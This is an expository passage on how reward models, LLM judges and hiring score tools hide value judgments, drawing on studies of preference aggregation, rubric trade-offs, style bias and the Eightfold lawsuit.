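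Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% are well off and that we could measure how much each group gains or loses:

| | Well-off users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average benefit | Users who prefer it |
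|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mentions the grant | −1 | +20 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Answer leaves it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Users benefit on average when the chatbot mentions the grant, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out, because each choice between two answers shows only which one someone preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices, however many there are.

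The problem doesn't arise if people differ only through random noise that affects every answer in the same way, because the reward model then puts answers in the same order as average benefit would. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences are not always the ones a developer should listen to. A developer who wanted to maximise average benefit would have to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which is a value judgment. Using the Borda count involves a different value judgment, but nothing in a pooled dataset shows that anyone has made it.

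It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with 100 people, the 60 who prefer A could pretend to like B least, ranking A first, C second and B third. A's win rate would stay at 0.6 and B's would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, putting A first. Most paid raters probably don't plan to do this, but people with a stake in how a chatbot answers political questions might.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

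To find out where hidden context matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler of two versions, it estimates an average score and a variance. An answer that everyone likes equally gets a narrow range, and one that people disagree about gets a wide range. For a whole dataset, they calculate:

*r*² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within answers)

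The closer *r*² is to 1, the more of the variation comes from the answers themselves. A low value suggests that something outside the data is influencing people's choices.

They tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which criterion a rater had used. With the simpler version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone and 0.53 for both together. With the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method therefore detected the mixture both times, but an *r*² of 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from the harmlessness choices alone in the other. A developer with no other dataset for comparison would find the number hard to interpret. It also doesn't show what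 people disagree about, so the researchers recommend reading the disputed answers.

They also tested ordinary reward models, which give single scores, on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The last row uses a model that gives ranges:

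| Choices used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, scored near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model gives each answer a single score, which hides a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Nobody wrote that trade-off down, and it depends partly on how many choices of each kind the dataset contains. Twice as many helpfulness choices would presumably have moved the balance towards helpfulness.

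In the last row, the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, so that an answer had to do reasonably well by both standards. This cut the rate of harmful preferences by almost half and reduced helpfulness only slightly. It works well for jailbreaks, where the harm is serious and a refusal does little harm. But it is also a value judgment, because it gives the most weight to the least favourable view. In the Pell Grant example, the worst outcome of mentioning the grant is −1 and the worst outcome of leaving it out is 0, so a reward model that scored this way would also favour leaving it out.

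### Separate objectives and stated preferences

A developer who knows which question each rater answered can train two reward models and combine them openly:

total = *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness

This brings back a stated weight that people can argue about, but also the problem of scale, because Bradley-Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose. If raters agree 73% of the time about a typical difference in helpfulness and 88% about a typical difference in harmlessness, the score gaps are about 1 and 2, respectively. With equal weights, harmlessness would have roughly twice the effect, simply because raters agreed about it more often.

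Raters often leave no record of what they were looking for. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,794 votes from Arena on creative and everyday prompts. Voters had picked a winner in 79% of cases, but two other people who reviewed a sample of 50 found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o suggest reasons someone might prefer each answer. The reasons for choosing the winners and the losers looked much alike, because some voters wanted detail where others wanted brevity.

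A reward model can learn little from such votes once they are pooled. The best of the seven models that Jia and colleagues tested scored 84% on a standard benchmark that emphasises correctness, but agreed with Arena's voters on these prompts only about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Better training might raise the 69%, but a single score can't reflect the preferences of two people who want opposite things.

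They therefore trained reward models that take a written preference, such as "concise and direct", along with the prompt and the answers. One picked the answer that fitted the stated preference 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1. The test was somewhat easier than it sounds because GPT-4o had written each preference after seeing the two answers, so the preference usually pointed to one of them. The test shows that the reward model can apply a stated preference, but it didn't measure how well people can state their own.

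Jia and colleagues also used these reward models to rank language models on 522 everyday prompts. The rankings when they asked for long answers and when they asked for short ones were close to opposites, with a correlation of −0.83. A leaderboard with one overall ranking for these prompts has to reflect one length preference or average the two rankings into an order that may suit neither.

Arena has since added reward models to its own ratings. On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it launched AutoEvals, which rank AI models using reward models based on millions of users' votes. AutoEvals can rank models without waiting for new votes, but any preference the reward models learned from past voters also affects the rankings of models those voters never saw.

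### From a score to a model's behaviour

Someone who disagrees with a leaderboard can ignore it and pick the model in fifth place. Users can't ignore a reward model's scores in the same way, because developers have already used those scores to train the AI model before releasing it.

Training can also exaggerate a narrow result, so that a preference most people hold only slightly becomes what a chatbot does for nearly everyone. In the example with 100 people, B's win rate of 0.7 is not far above A's 0.6, and a leaderboard would show them close together. But a chatbot trained to get the highest reward should give B every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

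The user then sees one answer and no score. A low-income student who asks the admissions chatbot how to pay for university gets advice that leaves out the Pell Grant, and can notice the omission only if they already know about the grant.

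## AI judges that give an overall verdict

Developers fit reward models to people's votes, but an LLM judge usually works from written instructions, so the person using it can at least tell it what to look for. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical prompt, which contains the user's request, the answer to be graded and a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. The prompt may also include a reference answer worth 5. The judge must write feedback before giving a whole-number score.

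Other judges compare two answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions taken from Chatbot Arena. The judge answers each question itself, then compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and rates which is better and by how much. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model, and a Bradley-Terry formula turns these into a score.

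A rubric for such a judge might list correctness, completeness, safety and concision as criteria. It rarely includes a rule for choosing between a more complete answer and a more concise one.

### Why a rubric can leave the winner open

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and that the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria, and an answer either passes (1) or fails (0) each of them:

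| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

Both weightings fit the rubric, because the rubric doesn't mention weights. A new student planning a term's travel might prefer A, and one late for an exam might prefer B. Even if a judge scored all four criteria accurately, the rubric wouldn't determine which answer wins.

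Pan and colleagues propose a test for such cases. It calculates A's lead over B under every weighting that the rubric permits and takes the lowest and highest results. A wins if both are positive, and B wins if both are negative. Otherwise, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the travel example, let *t* be the combined weight of the first two criteria, which are the ones A passes. A's lead is then:

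*t* − (1 − *t*) = 2*t* − 1

If *t* can be anything from 0.30 to 0.70, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, so neither side wins under every weighting. If the university then requires the first two criteria to carry at least 55% of the weight, A's lead is at least 0.10, and A wins under every permitted weighting. That requirement is a value judgment, but anyone can read it and object.

The limits on a single weight can matter just as much. If four criteria each weigh between 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that is ahead on three and behind on the fourth always wins, because its lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. But if the fourth criterion is safety, and the rubric lets safety weigh up to 0.55, the lead can fall to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and the test produces no winner. Anyone who wants safety to be able to outweigh the other three criteria combined therefore has to state that in advance.

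Many judges name a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state the extra assumption it needs. The term refers only to the judge's output, not to its reasoning or intentions.

### Six judges and a forbidden majority rule

To measure how often this happens, Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench. Its 700 tasks are very simple, such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger. Five criteria apply to every answer: whether it is correct, includes two supporting facts, follows a format, stays under a word limit and contains a required word. Each task has six pairs of answers, for a total of 4,200. In 2,566 pairs, one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two are equal on every criterion, and in 1,345, each answer is better on at least one.

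In the main experiment, the judges saw a list of five results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", instead of the answers, so they couldn't misread them. The instructions told the judges to name a winner if one answer dominated, report equality if all five results were "same", and otherwise reply that the result was undetermined. The instructions also prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting.

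Six open-weight models took the test with any reasoning mode switched off. All six handled every one of the 2,855 dominance and equality pairs correctly. On the conflicts they did much worse:

| Judge | Conflicts where it named a winner (of 1,345) | Share | Same winner after A and B swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 26% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22% | 165 |
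| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 18% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 9% | 0 |

The last column separates something like a preference from a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. In 766 pairs, GLM chose "A" in both orders, so it picked a different answer each time. Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported winners, about a quarter, stayed the same when the order was swapped. All 577 were ahead on more criteria, so these verdicts followed the majority rule that the instructions had forbidden. In the 518 conflicts where each answer led on the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same winner in both orders.

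Counting criteria gives them equal weight. The judges in this experiment had little other basis for a verdict, because the lists didn't name the criteria, and a judge that couldn't tell correctness from a word limit couldn't give correctness more weight. The result therefore shows that these models tend to count criteria when they should stop, but not that they consider a word limit as important as a right answer.

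Pan and colleagues also gave the six judges the full answers and an ordinary instruction to say which was better overall, with ties allowed. This is much closer to normal use, since few people tell a judge to withhold its verdict. The comparison covered 849 conflicts that would stay open even if correctness counted at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as the rest. The judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of them. They weren't breaking any rule, and the required output left no room for an explanation. But anyone who collected those verdicts would see thousands of clear winners and no sign of the assumptions behind them.

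### Judges that reason first

Models that reason before answering follow the rule almost perfectly. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on all 243 possible lists of five results, in both orders and three formats, three times each. The models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and got every dominance and equality case right. With reasoning switched off, the same models named an unsupported winner in 2,075 of the 9,720 judgments, or 21%. In one of the two errors made with reasoning on, EXAONE identified a four-to-one conflict but still named the option favored by four of the five results.

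Part of the problem with weaker judges is that they fail to apply a rule, and better models fix that. But a rule only helps if someone has written one. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When the instructions left the trade-off open and let it explain itself or call the result undetermined, it named a winner in 176 cases (44%). In 119 cases (29.8% of the 400), it named a winner without stating the assumption it needed, and in 52 of those 119 it gave no explanation at all.

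How often it named a winner depended on how lopsided the count was:

| Criteria on which each answer led | Cases | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the count was uneven and GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner, it picked the answer with the higher count. This time it was given the text of the criteria, which showed that one was about getting the answer right and another about including a particular word. When it stated its assumption, it most often described counting.

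These tasks are artificial, and Pan and colleagues chose the mix of conflicts, so the percentages don't show how often judges do this in ordinary use. Five of the six judges in the main experiment have 24 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and only one leading commercial model was tested. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol also changed two things at once, because the model was both given an explicit rule and limited to returning a verdict.

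A smaller test used real answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner despite reporting a conflict in 36 cases. In 29 of them it stated why one criterion should prevail, which it did more often than in the earlier test. This may be because an answer about a real problem gives a judge more to discuss than an answer about 66 and 11.

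But the same test showed that a conflict can also disappear when a judge scores the criteria differently from people. In 23 of the pairs, all four people agreed which answer was ahead on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. By their judgments, the explicit rule required every judge to withhold a verdict. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because by its own scores the winner was better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. For example, a judge that rates the more helpful answer as at least as truthful finds no conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness.

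### How researchers estimate a judge's weights

Researchers can estimate a judge's weights by regression, much as Berg and colleagues did for ESG raters. They have the judge score many answers overall and on each criterion, then fit a formula that reproduces the overall verdicts from the criteria scores. If style gets a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.2, one step up in style offsets three steps down in correctness, regardless of the rubric's instructions on correctness. For a judge that only picks the better of two answers, researchers use logistic regression, as lenders do, to predict the winner from the differences between the answers.

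*R*² is the share of the variation in verdicts that the formula accounts for. A value near 1 means the criteria scores explain the verdicts, while a low value means the verdicts depend on something else.

These estimates are unreliable when two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, because the computer can't separate their effects on the verdict. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) add in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* that LLM judges tend to give scores near the middle of the scale. A criterion on which nearly everything gets a 3 can receive a low weight even if it matters a great deal to the verdict.

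### Style and substance in older judges

Feuer and colleagues reported in 2024 that style dominated the overall verdicts of AI judges. They asked judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. Across four judges, a model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

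This is weak evidence on its own, because a judge that favored an answer overall may have given it higher scores on every criterion. So Feuer and colleagues also altered the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

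Most people would rather get a rude answer that is right than a polite one that is wrong. But the changes weren't of equal size, since altering a single fact leaves most of an answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. A judge also can't penalise an error it doesn't detect, however much weight it gives to correctness. The 13% therefore reflects both the judge's weighting and the errors it fails to detect, though the effect is the same for someone choosing a model from the resulting leaderboard.

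A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used regression to test whether judges' verdicts followed from their own scores on the five criteria. They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, which explained only two to four percentage points more. This much of the variation remained unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
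| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given. That may be too harsh, because the instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters in the field in question. A judge that put safety first for a medical question and completeness first for a history question would have been following those instructions, but a formula with one set of weights would not fully explain its verdicts.

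Chance accounts for some of the rest. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers repeated the same judgments at a setting that lets a model's output vary, and 13.6% of verdicts changed on average.

The judges also barely distinguished between the criteria. Scores for most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, so a judge that rated an answer highly for completeness usually rated it highly for correctness and style too. This resembles the rater effect in ESG ratings. Conciseness was an exception, but it had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts.

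None of this is visible in the published ranking. Once Arena-Hard-Auto turns the verdicts into scores, the five criteria explain 99.8% of the variation between models. Feuer and colleagues blame the conversion, which forces inconsistent verdicts onto a single scale and counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. Averaging over 500 questions probably also raises that figure, because random errors cancel out. A reader of the leaderboard would think the judge had followed its rubric closely.

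### What newer judges reward

These studies used models that are now old, and newer judges seem to give more weight to substance. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted the choices of 19 judges to 87 attributes of the answers, and scaled the weights so that their average absolute value is 1. One version of the fit used each judge's own ratings of the attributes, and the other used the majority's ratings for all 19 judges.

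| Attribute | Weight with the judge's own ratings | Weight with the majority's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Quality of strategy | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Following instructions | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Hallucination | −2.24 | −1.49 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |

Harmfulness has the largest weight in the first column and less than half that weight in the second. One likely reason is that judges differ in which answers they treat as harmful. Each strongly penalises the answers it treats as harmful, so a developer who replaced one judge with another could get different verdicts even if both put the same weight on avoiding harm. *JudgeProfile* also warns that overlap between attributes affects the weights, and 87 attributes are bound to overlap a lot.

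Presentation still counts for more than it should. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. Two people judging the same pairs preferred it 57% of the time. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, which would justify a small preference, but not one of 97%.

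The same problem appears in more specialised work. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that when judges rate research ideas, a change in writing style affects their clarity scores most and their feasibility scores next. A change in the clarity score is reasonable, but an experiment doesn't become more feasible because someone describes it better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that a more diverse set of citations raised the win rate of answers to scientific questions by 5 to 8 percentage points with four LLM judges, a stronger effect than with people. The judges couldn't look up the cited works, so they were rewarding the appearance of good sourcing.

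### Renumbering the scale

If an AI judge worked purely from the descriptions in its rubric, it wouldn't matter which number stood beside each description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, then converting the scores back and comparing them with the originals. Judges' scores also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the original rubric twice and counted only the additional disagreement caused by the reversal. This additional disagreement exceeded their threshold of two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On one benchmark with a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 96% of the time when it repeated the task, but only 62% when the scale was reversed.

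Smaller changes also affect scores. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 16% to 28% of its scores when they listed the rubric's levels in a different order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of toxic language with people's. With a scale from −3 to 3, 73% of the set-ups were off by more than 0.2 points on average (converted to a seven-point scale), compared with 13% with a scale from 0 to 1. A company that uses such ratings to decide which posts to remove could therefore end up with a stricter or more lenient policy because of the scale someone chose.

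A score can also change when only the judge changes and the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges from different model families disagree 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, even after correcting for how generously each one scores. A panel of five judges from one company therefore doesn't provide five independent opinions.

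### Rubrics with points

The obvious alternative is to write the weights down. In HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle conversations about health, OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for 5,000 conversations and give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. A formula does the rest:

score = points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

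The doctors therefore set the trade-offs, and anyone can look them up and disagree. A patient might give more weight than a doctor would to a kind tone or the cost of a treatment.

Negative points penalise things an answer shouldn't do. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about medication and 5 for plain language, and takes away 8 for an invented drug dose. An answer that does all four scores (20 − 8)/20 = 60%. One that only tells the patient to call an ambulance scores 10/20 = 50%. The answer with the invented dose scores higher because the rubric lets points for good advice offset the penalty. A doctor who thinks nothing can make up for an invented dose would need a rule like the guardrails in AutomationBench-AA.

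The formula also affects how much a point is worth, because each conversation counts equally in the final average, however many points it has. Ten points are worth half the score in a conversation with 20 positive points but a tenth in one with 100. So two doctors who both gave 10 points for calling an ambulance may have given it very different weights in the overall result.

Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria that earn points. Testers can deduct points for length, but they have to decide how many. Suppose a 250-word answer scores 60% and a 650-word answer scores 66%. If the deduction is 1 percentage point for every 100 words over 250, the long answer still scores higher, at 62%. At 2 points, it drops to 58% and scores lower. At 1.5 points, they tie. Choosing the rate means deciding how much of a patient's time and attention an extra piece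 of advice is worth. A frightened person with chest pain might choose a different rate from someone reading up on a chronic illness.

When a grader adds up points for separate criteria, the weight of each criterion can often be recovered from the results. *Autorubric* (2026) used regression to estimate these weights for student answers that teaching assistants had graded with a rubric, based on the total scores and the criteria each student met. The estimates matched the actual points almost exactly on three of four questions, with an *R*² of at least 0.985. On the fourth, *R*² was only 0.54, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks for a correct response without ticking any individual criteria. They had graded those answers as a whole, so the written weights didn't explain the marks.

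Bang and colleagues calculate weights from data instead of having experts assign points. For example, they check how well each criterion separates product reviews that many readers found helpful from those that few did. The weights are explicit and reproducible, but they reflect whatever those readers valued. If readers preferred amusing reviews to accurate ones, the formula would rate amusing reviews higher too.

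### People do it too

A fair objection is that human graders also fill the gaps in a rubric without saying so. A teacher who gives a bold essay with spelling mistakes a better mark than a dull one without any rarely writes down how much weight each quality got. The teaching assistants in *Autorubric* and the admissions committee members Dawes studied were all human judges.

The MultiPref data confirm that people do this, and in different ways. Pan and colleagues found that raters picked opposite overall winners in seven of the 23 pairs where all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. In four of those seven, the opposing raters had given identical scores on every criterion, so the split must come from how they weighed the criteria or from something outside the rubric. When one answer dominated or the two were equal, raters never picked opposite winners.

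Most disagreement between people, though, starts with their scores on the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons in which one answer dominated on the rater's own scores and one, not always the same one, dominated on the average scores of the other three raters. Raters' overall verdicts went against their own scores in 0.6% of cases and against the other raters' average scores in 28.8%. Using one other rater instead of the average made little difference. The test leaves out comparisons in which each answer is better on some criterion, so it can't show how people weigh one criterion against another.

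In another dataset, HUMAINE, people compared two models on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and then chose an overall winner. When one model was ahead on three criteria and behind on the fourth, people who chose a winner picked that model about 96% of the time. Counting criteria, as the LLM judges did, is therefore often a good guess at what people would say. According to Pan and colleagues' figures, people picked the other model in about 6% of cases when it was ahead on trust and safety, and in about 3% when it was ahead on one of the other criteria. Safety therefore carried more weight than any other single criterion, but most people didn't let it outweigh the other three together.

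Individual raters also seem to have fairly stable priorities. Pan and colleagues used up to four of each MultiPref rater's earlier choices to narrow down that person's weights. Where those weights were enough to predict the rater's choice in a new conflict, the prediction was correct in 90 of 106 cases. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fit even those few earlier choices.

LLM judges aren't uniquely opaque, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that they are more consistent with themselves than human experts are. But this consistency has a drawback when a rubric leaves the winner open. If four people disagree about an answer, their split vote shows that the question is contested. A single LLM judge that settles the same conflict the same way every time gives no such sign, and a developer may use it to grade millions of answers.

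## AI scores for job applicants and students

Employers and schools also use software to grade people. Some of it works like a credit score, with weights fitted to past decisions, and some prompts a language model for a number.

### How Eightfold makes a match score

Eightfold, a Californian company, sells recruitment software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. On a page about its matching model, Eightfold explains that the score rates a candidate against one job and is not a general grade for the person, so the same person gets different scores for different jobs.

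In Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, one of its engineers describes three steps:

1. Language models turn the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The software calculates further features, most of which measure how similar the candidate is to something else.
3. A model fitted to past recruitment combines hundreds of features into a probability, which Eightfold scales to between 0 and 5 and rounds.

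The features in the second step include:

- **Skills:** how well the candidate's skills match the job's, counted once for all skills and once for recent ones.
- **Job titles:** how close the candidate's current title is to the vacancy, and which title they are statistically most likely to hold next.
- **Employers:** how much the candidate's past employers resemble those associated with the job.
- **"Hireability":** whether the candidate is likely to join a company like this one next.
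- **Ideal candidates:** how much the candidate resembles successful current or former staff and the hiring manager.

These features involve value judgments about what makes a good applicant. In Eightfold's embeddings, Google is very close to Microsoft and far from KFC. On this feature, an engineer who spent five years on KFC's ordering system would therefore look like a worse match for Microsoft than one who did similar work at Google. Hireability is an odd thing to predict about people who have already applied, since they have shown that they want the job. It makes more sense when a recruiter is searching for people who haven't applied.

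Eightfold describes these features in detail but doesn't say how much each one counts. Recruiters can see a breakdown by skills, work history and job title. They can also change the scores by editing the job's requirements or adding ideal candidates, so the employer makes some of the value judgments.

Rounding to the nearest half point leaves only 11 possible scores, so a job with 400 applicants will have many ties. It can also put two almost identical applicants half a point apart. If their unrounded scores are 3.74 and 3.76, they get 3.5 and 4, and a recruiter who reads only applications with at least 4 points will never see the first one.

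Other hiring tools handle weights differently. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) describes a product from the company Gem in which a language model scores CVs on criteria that the recruiter chooses and weights. Eightfold's separate AI Interviewer takes an unweighted average of the scores on all its criteria. According to BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), hiring managers see only that average, not the individual scores.

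### What counts as a good match

Eightfold says its model ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", using data on who applied, who advanced, who was hired and who thrived in similar jobs. These are different outcomes for a model to predict. The engineer also writes that the formula favours candidates who are likely to "succeed at securing the job", which is different from doing the job well.

Two invented applicants show the difference:

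| | Chance of being hired, judging by past decisions | Chance of doing well if hired | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Sam | 10% | 90% | 9% |

A score puts Rosa first if it is fitted to past hiring decisions or to people who were hired and then did well. Sam comes first only if the score predicts how well each applicant would do if hired. Eightfold doesn't say how it balances these outcomes.

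Performance is also the hardest of them to learn about. An employer that hires one of 200 applicants finds out how well only that person works, while a lender that approves 70 of 100 applicants eventually finds out whether those 70 repaid. Employers are also less likely than lenders to accept risky applicants just to learn how they do.

If the model predicts who gets hired, the data contain an outcome for all 200 applicants, but that outcome is the employer's own decision. Suppose a company has always turned down people who trained abroad. A model fitted to its decisions will treat foreign training as a sign of a bad match, and the company will have no record of how those people would have performed.

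Eightfold's *Evaluating AI fairness and accuracy in hiring models* reports that the match score's accuracy is equivalent to a Gini coefficient of 0.70. If Eightfold tested the score against employers' decisions to interview or hire, this figure measures how well the score predicts those decisions, not whether they were good.

### What two applicants allege

On 20 January 2026, two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California on behalf of everyone it had scored. They argue in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the score is a kind of consumer report, like a credit report, and that applicants have a right to see and correct it.

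Nobody disputes that Eightfold produces a score between zero and five, as Fortune (2026) notes. But Kistler and Bhaumik also allege that:

- Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity.
- It uses such data to infer applicants' attitudes, intelligence and other traits that they never mentioned.
- Employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them.

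Eightfold denies the first allegation. Its *AI you can trust* says the company uses information that applicants submit and data that its customers authorise, and that it does not "scrape social media and the like" to assess someone's fit for a job. It also says the company's model doesn't replace human decisions and that recruiters can hire anyone they choose.

Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal and other companies. Sruti Bhaumik says Microsoft sent her an automated rejection two days after she applied for a job there. Neither woman got an interview for any of the jobs, but that doesn't prove that low scores were the reason. Both say nobody gave them a copy of their reports.

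### Testing what a language model rewards in a CV

Some employers may skip the fitted formula and ask a language model for a score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts to have models rate how well a CV fits a job with a single score from 1 to 10. One prompt describes a strong match as having relevant background, industry experience and skills, and a less likely match as having significant gaps in background, skills or industry relevance. A candidate with excellent skills from the wrong industry doesn't clearly fit either description, so the score depends on how much weight the model gives to industry.

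Researchers can estimate such trade-offs by varying one part of a CV at a time. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimated them using invented freelancers and project briefs, with every combination of the characteristics it varied (a full factorial design). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chance of hiring each freelancer from 0 to 10, and the researchers then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the score.

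This avoids the overlap in real CVs, where people with degrees may also have better-known employers. Suppose researchers vary experience, a degree and a career gap, and find that this formula fits a model's scores:

score = 4 + 0.4 × (extra years of experience) + 1.2 × (degree) − 0.8 × (career gap)

A degree then makes up for three fewer years of experience, and a career gap lowers the score as much as having two fewer years. If the researchers also vary the names on the CVs, they can fit the formula separately for men and women. They might find that a gap lowers women's scores by 1.2 points and men's by 0.4, a difference that the average of 0.8 would hide. These results don't show how much a career gap should lower a score.

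The way an employer asks an AI model to rate a CV also changes how much a qualification counts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) took CVs matched to job descriptions and removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Three changes moved scores out of 100 the most, coarser scales less, and pass-or-fail verdicts the least. All the models reliably detected the added qualifications when they checked the CVs against a rubric.

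A qualification may affect a model's assessment without changing its verdict. That is reasonable if a CV's score drops from 85 to 75 and still passes. But when the model is asked only for a pass or fail, it also sets the cut-off, and the employer can't see how close each applicant came to it.

Group membership can affect these judgments even when only the name on the CV changes. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 different first names on 554 real CVs and used three embedding models to compare them with 571 job descriptions. They ran 27 tests, each covering one model and one of nine occupations. After a correction in August 2026, white-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, according to the recruitment software vendor Pin. This percentage shows how often those names had a significant advantage, but not how large it was.

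Other results are more favourable to AI. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Eightfold staff, found that some general-purpose models severely underrated candidates from certain minority groups, while Eightfold's own match score was more accurate and more even across groups. Workday, another large maker of recruitment software, grades candidates from A to D on how closely they match a job. Its *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that a March 2026 test found no disparate impact across five job profiles. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but the results suggest that scoring tools can be less biased than the worst language models.

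### What bias audits leave out

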